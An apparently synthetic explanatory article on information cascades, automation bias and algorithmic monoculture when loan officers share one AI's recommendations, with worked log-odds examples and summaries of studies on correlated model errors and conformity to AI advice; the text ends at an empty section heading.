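# Conformity Cascades in Organisations That Use AI Recommendations, and What Human Gatekeepers Can Do About Them

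## Cascades, shared recommendations and gatekeepers: the basic ideas

In an information cascade, people follow earlier decisions regardless of their own judgement, so their decisions add no new evidence. Economists developed the theory in the early 1990s to explain why crowds converge quickly, and often on the wrong choice. The theory is also relevant to organisations in which several people consult the same artificial intelligence (AI) system about the same matter. They can all make the same mistake, and each person may treat the previous person's agreement as a new reason to agree. A common safeguard is a human gatekeeper, who reviews the AI's recommendation, or the decision colleagues have based on it, before it takes effect.

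In this example, which uses invented numbers, five loan officers on a bank's credit committee decide whether to lend to a firm. Each officer has a private judgement, which is the conclusion they would draw from the file alone. It is right 70% of the time, and the officers make their errors independently. Half of all applicants would repay. The bank also has an AI that recommends "approve" or "decline" for each application. This is a shared recommendation because all five officers see the same output. A strong AI is right 85% of the time, and a weak one 60%.

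One morning the recommendation is "approve", which is wrong because the firm will default within the year. The five officers vote in turn, and all approve. A reviewer, who must sign before the bank pays out, looks at the recommendation and the five votes, and signs. The decision now appears to be supported by the recommendation and the separate judgements of six people.

Different events could have produced that paper. Each officer may have read the recommendation alone and taken it as settling the matter. Their errors are then correlated, meaning they fall on the same cases more often than they would if the officers judged independently. Five independent officers who are each wrong 30% of the time would all be wrong about the same file in 0.3⁵ of cases, roughly one in 400. Officers who rely on a common source will all be wrong far more often than that, even if they have never spoken to each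 other.

The problem may also lie with one person who conforms, changing her stated judgement to match others. The fourth officer would be conforming if she found the accounts alarming but voted to approve because three colleagues and the AI had favoured approval.

A cascade, by contrast, is a property of the sequence of votes. If every officer from the third onwards would have voted "approve" whatever the file contained, those votes carry no information about the firm, even if the officers cast them sincerely. A cascade involves conformity and produces correlated errors, so the three ideas are easy to confuse, but their remedies differ. Hiding the officers' votes from one another would prevent a cascade, but not the errors that arise when five people read the same wrong recommendation.

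### The classic cascade, without any AI

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models cascades using only a queue of people and a yes-or-no choice. Each person holds a private signal, a hint that is right with a known probability, and sees what everyone ahead has chosen but not why. The credit committee fits this description when its AI is switched off.

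The first officer votes as she reads the file. The second can infer her reading from her vote. If his own reading agrees, he votes the same way; if it disagrees, the two cancel and he has no reason to prefer either answer. Suppose that in a tie he goes by his own reading. Two approvals then mean two favourable readings, and the third officer can work out what they are worth. A sound firm produces two favourable readings with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, an unsound firm with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Sound and unsound firms are equally common, so the probability that this one is sound is

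0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845.

The third officer then opens the file, and it looks bad to her. A bad reading comes up 30% of the time for a sound firm and 70% of the time for an unsound one. The comparison becomes 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.147 against 0.09 × 0.7 = 0.063, and the probability that the firm is sound drops to 0.70. She should still approve. She would also have approved after a good reading, so the fourth officer learns nothing about the firm from her vote. He therefore has the same evidence from earlier votes as she had, and so does every officer after him.

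The same calculation is shorter in log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their log-odds add up. A favourable reading has odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and counts as +0.85, while an unfavourable one counts as −0.85. The third officer's total is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85, which again corresponds to a probability of 70%. Any total above zero favours approval. The same scale can include an AI, which *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats as one more signal shared by the whole queue.

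| Evidence that the firm is sound | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI recommends approval | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| One officer's favourable reading | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Two independent favourable readings | 0.845 | 5.44 | 1.69 |
| Strong AI recommends approval | 0.85 | 5.67 | 1.73 |
| Five independent favourable readings | 0.986 | 69.2 | 4.24 |

Five approvals in a cascade justify 84.5% confidence (the row for two readings), because only the first two votes reflect what an officer saw in the file. Someone who reads the committee's minutes and takes the approvals for five separate opinions will be 98.6% confident (the row for five). With these numbers, the first two officers agree in 58% of cases. In 9% of all cases, they agree on the wrong answer and the rest of the committee follows.

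The 0.845 depends on what people do in a tie. Committee members follow their own reading, whereas an undecided person in the 1992 model tosses a coin. The third officer then cannot tell whether the second approval came from a reading or from the coin, so two approvals support a belief of only 0.75, though she still follows them. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025) uses the committee's rule for ties and finds that, at 70% accuracy, the eventual cascade is right with probability 0.84. With coin tosses, that probability is 0.75. Under either rule, a queue of any length does only somewhat better than a single officer, although the group would come close to certainty if people could see all the readings in a long queue.

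*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) uses an example to show how much information herding can waste. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and everyone initially believes that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private signal, and all the signals are of equal quality. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person's signal and the first person's choice cancel out, leaving only the initial belief that A is slightly more likely to be better, so she picks A too. She would have done so with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The same is true for everyone after, and all hundred end up in the worse restaurant. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have chosen B and the rest would have followed.

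Everyone in this story acts sensibly. The second diner does what is best for her, but those behind her lose the information that her choice could have given them. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality". He concludes that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices.

The order of speaking matters for the same reason. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else may follow at once, and the group then acts on one signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this theory, notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and that US Navy courts still use a similar order. The review also notes that cascades depend on coarse choices, such as approve or decline. If each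 officer instead stated a probability of repayment, the number would usually reflect small differences in private judgement, and later officers could go on learning from it.

These results are mathematical and assume idealised reasoners. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reported the first laboratory test. Subjects guessed in turn which of two urns was being used. Each saw a private draw from the urn, heard the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct answer. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow them. However, identical choices are weak evidence of a cascade, since people may agree because their private signals agree. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) therefore recorded subjects' stated beliefs as well as their choices.

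Evidence from outside student laboratories is more limited. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites experiments in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices against their own signals. It also cites a study of transplant queues, in which patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them. These studies of people copying people support the first half of the committee's story, in which earlier votes influence later ones, but they don't test the roles of the AI and the reviewer.

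### Two reasons to go along

In a cascade, people conform because they think others know something, which psychologists call informational conformity. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experimental evidence from Deutsch and Gerard (1955) that people are more open to it when they are less certain of their own judgement. In normative conformity, people go along with others because disagreement is uncomfortable or because colleagues punish it. The fourth officer may be privately sure that the loan is bad but vote for it anyway, because the head of lending has already approved it and would resent an objection.

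People can also conform to protect their careers. Banerjee contrasts his model with one by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in which managers imitate earlier managers because their rewards depend on convincing a superior that they are right. A loan officer has a similar reason to conform, because a bad loan that the AI and four colleagues also approved does less damage to the officer's reputation than one the officer approved alone.

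A vote to approve looks the same whichever of these motives is behind it, but the motive affects how the voter responds to new evidence. Cascades are fragile because they rest on the readings of a few early voters. Suppose a credit agency's report, no more reliable than one officer's reading, arrives after the third vote and points to default. A fourth officer with a bad reading will then think the loan equally likely to be good or bad, and will follow his own reading. By contrast, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues, conformity that rests on sanctions grows more robust as more people join, and a little news does not shift it. An organisation that treats every unanimous vote as an information problem will therefore circulate more reports to people who already know the loan is bad but approve it to avoid sanctions.

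### Over-trust and automation bias

Conformity to an AI can involve over-trust, which is a belief, and automation bias, which is a behaviour. A person who over-trusts an AI believes it is more accurate than it is. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to miss what the system fails to flag, because of inadequate checking.

Over-trust can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose the bank runs the weak AI, which is right 60% of the time, but an officer believes it is right 85% of the time. She therefore gives its recommendation a weight of 1.73 instead of 0.41, about four times what it deserves. The AI recommends approval, but she studies the file properly and thinks the firm is unsound. On her mistaken figures the total is 1.73 − 0.85 = 0.88, a 71% chance that the firm is sound, so she approves. On the true figures it is 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, a 39% chance,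 so she should decline.

A reviewer can show automation bias without over-trusting the AI. Suppose he knows that it is wrong in four cases out of ten, but he has thirty files to clear before lunch and accepts its recommendations without opening the files. Telling him the AI's error rate will not help, because he already knows it. In practice, automation bias and over-trust often reinforce each other, since a person who believes that a system is nearly always right has little reason to check it.

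### What makes someone a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a person between the AI and the final decision who can pass, change or block a recommendation. A gatekeeper may work upstream of the committee, examining the AI's output before any officer sees it, or downstream, like the reviewer in the example, examining the decision the officers have based on it. An auditor who samples last year's loans and a clerk who must forward every approval are not gatekeepers, because neither can change or block a current recommendation. Some research uses the word differently, for managers who influence whether an organisation adopts AI at all, as in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, a survey experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

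The classic model gives some support for having a reviewer decide last. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a better-informed person who decides late can break a cascade, because they rely more on their private information than earlier people did. But the reviewer has to be considerably better informed than the officers. Suppose again that there is no AI, and that the committee is in an approval cascade where the votes imply an 84.5% chance that the firm is sound. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time, like the officers, and who reads the file as bad would conclude, as the third officer did, that the chance is 70%. Signing is therefore reasonable and involves no over-trust or laziness. For the file alone to justify overturning the votes, the reviewer's reading would have to be right more than 84.5% of the time.

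A reviewer who could see the officers' notes would calculate a different sum. Suppose the first two officers read the file as good, and the other three read it as bad but voted to approve anyway. The vote is five to nil, but the readings add up to 2 × 0.85 − 3 × 0.85 = −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% chance that the firm is sound. The reviewer would then have grounds to block the loan before forming any opinion of the accounts.

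## How a shared recommendation makes separate decisions fail together

If the credit committee votes by sealed ballot, no cascade can start. The five officers can still make the same mistake, because they all read the same AI recommendation before voting.

### Five officers and one AI

Without the AI, the officers' mistakes partly cancel out. Each officer is right 70% of the time, and the committee decides by majority, so it errs only when at least three officers misread the same file. The chance that three, four or five of them read it correctly is

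10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, and all five officers are wrong in only 0.24% of cases.

Now suppose all five officers follow the strong AI. The committee is right 85% of the time, slightly more often than before. But whenever it is wrong, every officer is wrong, so unanimous mistakes rise from 0.24% of cases to 15%. When the committee approves a bad loan, there is no longer a dissenting vote that might warn the reviewer.

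Most real officers probably fall somewhere in between. Let each one follow the AI with probability r and otherwise judge alone. Write e for the AI's error rate and p for an officer's overall error rate. With the strong AI and r = 0.6 (an invented value, like the others in the example),

p = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.21.

Each officer now errs on 21% of files instead of 30%. How far their errors coincide depends on how much an officer's error rate differs between files the AI gets wrong and files it gets right. When the AI is wrong, an officer errs either by following it or by judging the file independently and misreading it, with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. When the AI is right, an officer errs only in the second way, with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The difference is 0.6, which equals r.

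Once it is settled whether the AI is right about a file, the officers' errors are independent. Their errors vary together only because the AI's failure raises everyone's chance of error by r at once. The AI's failure is a yes-or-no event with variance e(1−e), so the covariance of two officers' errors is r²e(1−e). Dividing by the variance of one officer's error, p(1−p), gives the correlation:

r²e(1−e) / [p(1−p)] = (0.36 × 0.1275) / (0.21 × 0.79) = 0.28.

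The correlation depends on r squared because the AI links two officers' decisions only when both officers follow it. Halving r from 0.6 to 0.3 therefore cuts the correlation by much more than half, to 0.06.

A correlation of 0.28 between the officers' errors makes unanimous mistakes much more likely. The probability that all five officers are wrong is 0.15 × 0.72⁵ + 0.85 × 0.12⁵, or 2.9%. For five independent officers with the same 21% error rate, it would be 0.04%.

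| Committee | One officer wrong | Error correlation | All five wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 0 | 0.24% | 83.7% |
| Strong AI, r = 0.6 | 21% | 0.28 | 2.9% | 85.8% |
| Strong AI, all follow | 15% | 1 | 15% | 85.0% |
| Weak AI, r = 0.6 | 36% | 0.38 | 7.7% | 64.6% |
| Weak AI, all follow | 40% | 1 | 40% | 60.0% |

With the strong AI, the majority is right more often when officers rely on the AI partially than when they ignore it or always follow it. The best value of r is about 0.35, where the majority is right 86.6% of the time, because enough officers still read the file to outvote those following the AI on some of its mistakes. With the weak AI, any reliance makes the majority less accurate.

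A shared recommendation also makes unanimous votes more common, but a reviewer should trust them somewhat less. Without an AI, all five officers agree on 17% of files, and a unanimous vote is right 98.6% of the time. With the strong AI and r = 0.6, they agree on 48% of files, and a unanimous vote is right 94% of the time.

### How a better algorithm can make a group worse

An AI can make every officer more accurate and still make the committee less accurate. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and everyone follows it. Each officer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the committee's falls from 83.7% to 80%. The same thing happens with any AI whose accuracy is between 70% and 83.7%. An officer who cares only about her own record would still do better by following it.

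*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result for competing organisations. It uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Total welfare is the combined true value of the two people hired.

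Suppose an algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human evaluator, and one firm has already used it and hired its top candidate. If a second firm uses the same algorithm, it must take the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator instead, it may be able to hire that evaluator's first choice, who may be someone else. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. Under that assumption, the second firm does better with its own evaluator.

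As the algorithm improves, its extra accuracy eventually makes up exactly for the lost independence, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. At that point, total welfare when both firms use the algorithm equals the value a firm with a human evaluator gets from hiring first plus the value it gets from hiring second, after a rival that used the algorithm. If both firms used human evaluators, the first value would stay the same. The second would rise, because the rival hiring first would be less accurate, and Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that it is better to hire after a less accurate rival, who is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Total welfare is therefore higher with two human evaluators.

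If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet, as in a prisoner's dilemma, these choices leave both firms worse off, because together they hire worse people than they would with two less accurate evaluators.

The loss can be small. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example with three candidates, it is about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect. Sharing is also worthwhile when the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans.

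*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms that choose their advice selfishly still achieve at least half the best possible total value, however many firms and sources of advice there are. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Raghavan's co-author is Jon.) The result assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The proof considers the people whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement. If rivals who move earlier hire people who make up at least half of that group's value, the total reaches half. Otherwise, more than half of that value remains available to firms that switch to the advice they would use under the best arrangement, and firms that decline to switch must already be doing at least as well as they would by switching.

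These theorems are about competitors who choose from what their rivals left behind. They fit two branches of the bank that pick borrowers from the same list, or two departments that hire from the same pool, but not a committee voting on a single loan. The committee's loss arises because a majority vote works less well as the votes become less independent.

### Measuring failures that everyone shares

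Kleinberg and Raghavan count the cost to the firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look instead at the applicant whom every employer rejects because they all screen with similar software. They call this outcome homogenization, and they measure it by dividing two rates:

share of people who fail with every decision-maker / product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates.

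The denominator is the rate of shared failure expected if the decisions were independent. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are as common as chance would predict, and a higher ratio means that the same people fail repeatedly more often than chance would predict.

The measure also works for the committee if a "failure" is a wrong vote on a file. With the strong AI and r = 0.6, the ratio is 0.029 / 0.21⁵, or about 71. If everyone follows the AI, the ratio is about 1,975 for the strong AI and only 39 for the weak one, even though the weak AI causes unanimous mistakes on 40% of files and the strong one on 15%. Bommasani and colleagues designed the ratio to separate homogenization from accuracy, so a bank choosing between AIs would also need the rate of shared failure itself and the majority's error rate, since three wrong votes are enough to approve a bad loan.

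Bommasani and colleagues extend the idea of monoculture from identical systems to systems that share components. On three algorithmic-fairness datasets, they found that models trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often. Results were mixed for models built on a shared foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Training only a small added layer consistently produced more homogeneous outcomes than retraining the whole model. Two products built on the same foundation model may therefore share more or fewer mistakes depending on how their makers adapted it.

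Asking the same system again is a weaker safeguard than it looks. If each officer opens a separate session with the bank's AI, the answers may differ in wording but share the same error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why several models trained from one dataset might all fail on the same case. Some errors come from randomness in the learning procedure, and training again may avoid them. Others come from the data. If the training records contain no members of a rare group of creditworthy borrowers, every model trained on them may reject that group, however often the training is repeated. The paper proves that, in the worst case, only more data can reduce this kind of shared failure. Its results are mathematical and concern training, but missing data is also a problem when officers put the same question to one finished model several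 times.

### Which objections hold inside one organisation

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 theorem. The paper uses theory and simulation, mostly about hiring markets, and some of its replies to critics depend on market features that a committee lacks.

The best-known objection to sharing an algorithm is exclusion, in which every firm rejects an applicant who scores poorly. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. A firm that loses its first choice to a rival hires the runner-up, so the same number of people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They say the same of lending, because creditors have roughly fixed sums to lend. But they accept that this reply fails if every firm takes anyone who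 scores above a fixed threshold. A committee that approves every firm it considers sound is closer to the threshold case.

Even so, exclusion is mainly a problem between organisations, because an applicant normally comes before the committee once. It matters inside the bank when a rejected applicant appeals or tries another branch, and the same AI advises there too. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) models college admissions and shows the value of an independent second chance. In the model, higher correlation between colleges' scores generally gets more students into their first choice, but as a group's own scores become more correlated across colleges, more of its members end up with no place.

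Another worry is that people will learn to tailor their applications to the one algorithm that matters, without becoming better candidates. Hedden and Raghavan think this could happen without monoculture too, since a candidate could pick one firm and tailor an application to its algorithm. That reply is weaker for a committee, because an applicant who needs three of five votes gains little by pleasing one independent officer, but may gain all five by tailoring the application to an AI that every officer follows.

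Hedden and Raghavan find more force in the objection that monoculture wastes information, because one algorithm can't draw on the separate knowledge of many judges. They offer three replies, which fare differently in a committee:

- Human judges are not independent either. Hiring managers share a culture and biases, and they tend to overrate attractive candidates, for example. This applies fully to loan officers who trained at the same bank, so the 83.7% for a committee without AI is probably too generous.
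- Competition rewards firms that find good candidates whom the shared algorithm missed. An officer has no similar reward, and concern for her career pushes her towards agreeing with the AI.
- An organisation can combine the separate judgements into one better recommendation, known as an ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and found that a shared ensemble hired the best people, closely followed by firms with independent rankings. Firms sharing one ordinary algorithm came last.

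The committee could build an ensemble of its own. Suppose the five officers write down their readings before they see the AI's recommendation, and the bank then adds the log-odds of all six opinions. The strong AI counts for about as much as two officers. The decision is then right 90.3% of the time, better than any committee in the table. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an ensemble of hiring managers across many firms is practical, because collecting all their opinions might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. This is less of a problem for a bank that already pays five officers to read each file, if they do read it.

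Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the most compelling objection to shared recommendations may be that they lead people to explore too little. In their model, people arrive one after another and choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares one record, an unlucky early run can make them abandon the better option for good. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all have the same bad luck. They prove that, over a long enough period, the shared record leads more often to a wrong conclusion about which option is better.

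Employers can't all hire the top candidate, so they have to try people further down the list. A bank is under similar pressure only if it still has money to lend after funding all the businesses the AI rates highly. Otherwise it may never lend to a type of business the AI rates poorly, and so never find out whether those businesses would have repaid. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a little variety in people's choices can be enough to prevent this. An officer who sometimes persuades the committee to overrule the AI could supply that variety.

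### What a second model adds

An organisation can buy a second model to check the first or to give different officers different recommendations. How much independence this adds depends on how often the two models fail on the same cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford.

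For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using models from different companies therefore does not guarantee different errors. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

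These percentages don't transfer directly to the committee, because a loan decision has only one wrong answer, and two models that are both wrong must have given it. The bank needs to know how often both are wrong about the same file. Two independent models with 15% error rates would both be wrong on 2.25% of files, and the second would contradict 85% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, both would be wrong on 8.6% of files, and the second would contradict only 43% of the first one's mistakes.

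Another test by Kim and colleagues is closer to the bank's task. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at around 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' scores, so any quirk in the human rating would look like an error the models shared.

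Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each pick one of the models at random and interview the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would leave out 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a separate simulation in which employers competed, firms hired the best people when each used one of the latest models. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. A bank should therefore not replace a strong model with a weak one just to get a different opinion.

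Using a second model to check the first can also give false reassurance. When Kim and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers, models less accurate than the grading model scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company as the grading model. These results come from test questions and simulations, and the résumé models date from 2024, so the results don't show how often today's models fail together in a working bank.

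### How much agreement is too much

Models can agree on a wrong answer for reasons other than a shared defect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 language models all got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. According to the paper, the cause was errors in the test, which the models' agreement exposed.

Officers' errors can also be correlated because some files are harder than others. Suppose the officers work without an AI and never talk, but half the files are easy and half are hard. Each officer misreads 10% of the easy files and 50% of the hard ones, so the average error rate is still 30%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.19, and all five are wrong on 1.6% of files, compared with 0.24% if their errors were independent. Someone who saw this difference might wrongly attribute it to a shared influence.

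*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applies this reasoning to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. Jo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability, then looked for agreement that these could not explain. On HELM, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, the correlation shrank, but the remaining pattern broadly followed who had built the models. The researchers conclude that the Hugging Face models do show some monoculture.

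The HELM result has another possible explanation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, but it appeared once they added models from other developers. Without other models for comparison, a question that all of OpenAI's models get wrong just looks hard. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when the models are all alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so analysts need to justify their baseline and check whether their conclusions hold under a different one.

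The choice of baseline matters most when a bank wants to know why its officers or models fail together. It matters less when the bank is deciding whether to buy a second model. If both models get a file wrong, the second doesn't help, whether they share a defect or the file is too hard for both. The bank can run both models on past loans and count how often the second is right when the first is wrong. But it knows the outcome only for firms that received a loan, so this test would show which defaults both models miss and almost nothing about the sound firms both would reject.

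## Why people side with an AI against their own judgement

Shared mistakes and cascades can start with the same small step. An officer reads a file one way, sees that the AI disagrees, and votes with the AI, which is often the right thing to do.

### When the AI knows more

The strong AI and an officer disagree on 36% of files, and the AI is right in 71% of those disagreements. An officer with nothing else to go on should therefore follow it. She will then give up a correct reading on 10.5% of all files, even though she trusts the AI only as much as its accuracy justifies. A vote for a wrong recommendation therefore does not prove that she over-trusts the AI.

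But 70% is only her average accuracy, and some files are much clearer than others. Suppose she notices that the applicant has counted the same invoices twice, and she is 95% sure that the firm is unsound. In log-odds, her reading contributes −2.94 and the AI's approval +1.73. The sum is −1.21, a 77% chance that she is right, so she should overrule the AI. With the weak AI, she should trust her own reading even on an average file.

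To follow an AI sensibly, people need some idea of how reliable it is and how reliable they are on the case in front of them. Many start with a favourable view of the AI. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran six experiments and found that lay people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. That may be reasonable, because algorithms often outperform human judgement. To learn whether people also follow an AI for other reasons, researchers need a task on which the person plainly knows better than the AI.

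### Following advice that is plainly wrong

The psychologist Solomon Asch devised the classic conformity task in the 1950s. A participant judged the lengths of lines in a group whose other members were working for Asch. On some trials, those members all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on 37% of those trials on average, even though the right answer was obvious, according to the summary in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026).

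Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, adapted this approach to AI. In four studies, 1,445 paid online workers classified images with AI recommendations. The task was simple enough for them to do perfectly without help, but "substantial percentages" of them followed wrong recommendations. The log-odds calculation can't justify this, because someone who is almost certain to be right alone should follow an AI only if it is even more likely to be right.

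An earlier conference paper, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), describes three studies with 1,085 people, who followed wrong recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. These figures are shares of tasks, not of people, and should not be cited as results of the four studies in the 2025 article. The 2023 paper also found that people conformed more to an algorithm's recommendations than to identical ones from humans. *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020), which presented the project's first results, similarly reported that wrong advice was highly persuasive when workers believed an AI had produced it, even compared with advice that seemed to come from a crowd.

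Earlier research suggested that people may behave this way because they believe the AI's judgement is better than theirs, or because they want to save themselves the effort of paying attention. In the 2025 article, Liel and Zalmanson propose a third explanation, normative pressure, which they trace to the legitimacy that society and workplaces give to algorithms. They measured this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, and their mediation analysis suggested that the discomfort explained part of the workers' tendency to follow wrong advice. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that made some people more uncomfortable than others, because the analysis relies on a correlation between what people feel and what they do.

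If the explanation is right, the problem is harder to fix. Showing an officer the AI's error rate could correct a mistaken belief about its accuracy, but would not make her more comfortable contradicting a system her employer bought and told her to use.

People conformed less in the 2025 studies when they thought their decisions had a large real-life impact. Paying people for correct answers similarly reduces conformity to other humans. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter in an open psychology textbook, describes a 2023 repeat of Asch's experiment by Franzen and Mader, in which the group that earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer conformed less. A loan officer's decisions have real consequences, which should make her more independent than a crowd-worker labelling pictures. However, the effect depends on how important she thinks a decision is, and she may not think the twentieth small loan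 of the day is very important.

### Evidence or social pressure

Discomfort is easiest to detect when the answer is obvious, because participants have little to learn from others. Most decisions in organisations are uncertain, so people have good reason to treat an AI's advice as evidence. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with a version of the cascade experiment in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*.

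In the first study, 60 people recruited online played an assistant physician who had to decide which of two illnesses an imaginary patient had. In each of 52 cases, they saw a symptom and one to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. The symptom and each diagnosis pointed to the correct illness two times out of three. Participants earned extra for deciding correctly and for stating their confidence accurately. Since all the evidence was equally reliable, the researchers could calculate how much weight each piece deserved and compare that with the weight people gave it. They measured weight in log-odds, on a scale where 1 is the correct weight.

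Participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.41, human advice 1.00 and AI advice 0.87, where 1 is the correct weight. They therefore relied too much on their own information and slightly too little on the AI. Zhong and colleagues interpret the gap between human and AI advice as normative influence, because the human clinicians were no more accurate than the AI ones. They also acknowledge that participants may not have believed the AI clinicians were as accurate. In either case, there was no sign of pressure to agree with the AI, which would have raised its weight above 1.

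The preference for human advice disappeared in a second study. Fifty people saw three advisers of one kind, human or AI, disagree with one of the other kind, with a chart showing how accurate each was. Human and AI advice both had a weight of 0.30, and the participants' own evidence had a weight of 0.72. Participants followed the three advisers about 75% of the time when the three were more accurate than the lone adviser, and about 32% of the time when they were less accurate. This was still far too weak a response to accuracy. Even when the evidence made one illness 99% likely, participants chose it only 68% of the time.

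The two sets of weights would lead an officer on the credit committee to vote differently when she reads a file as bad and the strong AI recommends approval. With the weights from the first study, the AI counts for 0.87 × 1.73 = 1.51 and her own reading for 1.41 × 0.85 = 1.20, so she follows the AI, though with less confidence than she should have. With the weights from the second study, the AI counts for 0.52 and her own reading for 0.61, so she votes against a recommendation she should follow. People who ignore good advice in this way are less accurate, but they also make fewer shared mistakes.

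The results support the view that people mostly use an AI's advice as information, much as they use a human's. But the studies were small and could rule out only large differences between the two. The results also don't contradict the discomfort that Liel and Zalmanson measured. Someone who is unsure of a diagnosis can disagree with an imaginary AI without seeming to defy it, but someone who sees a picture of a cat that an AI has labelled "dog" has to decide whether to contradict it outright.

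### What people say and what they think

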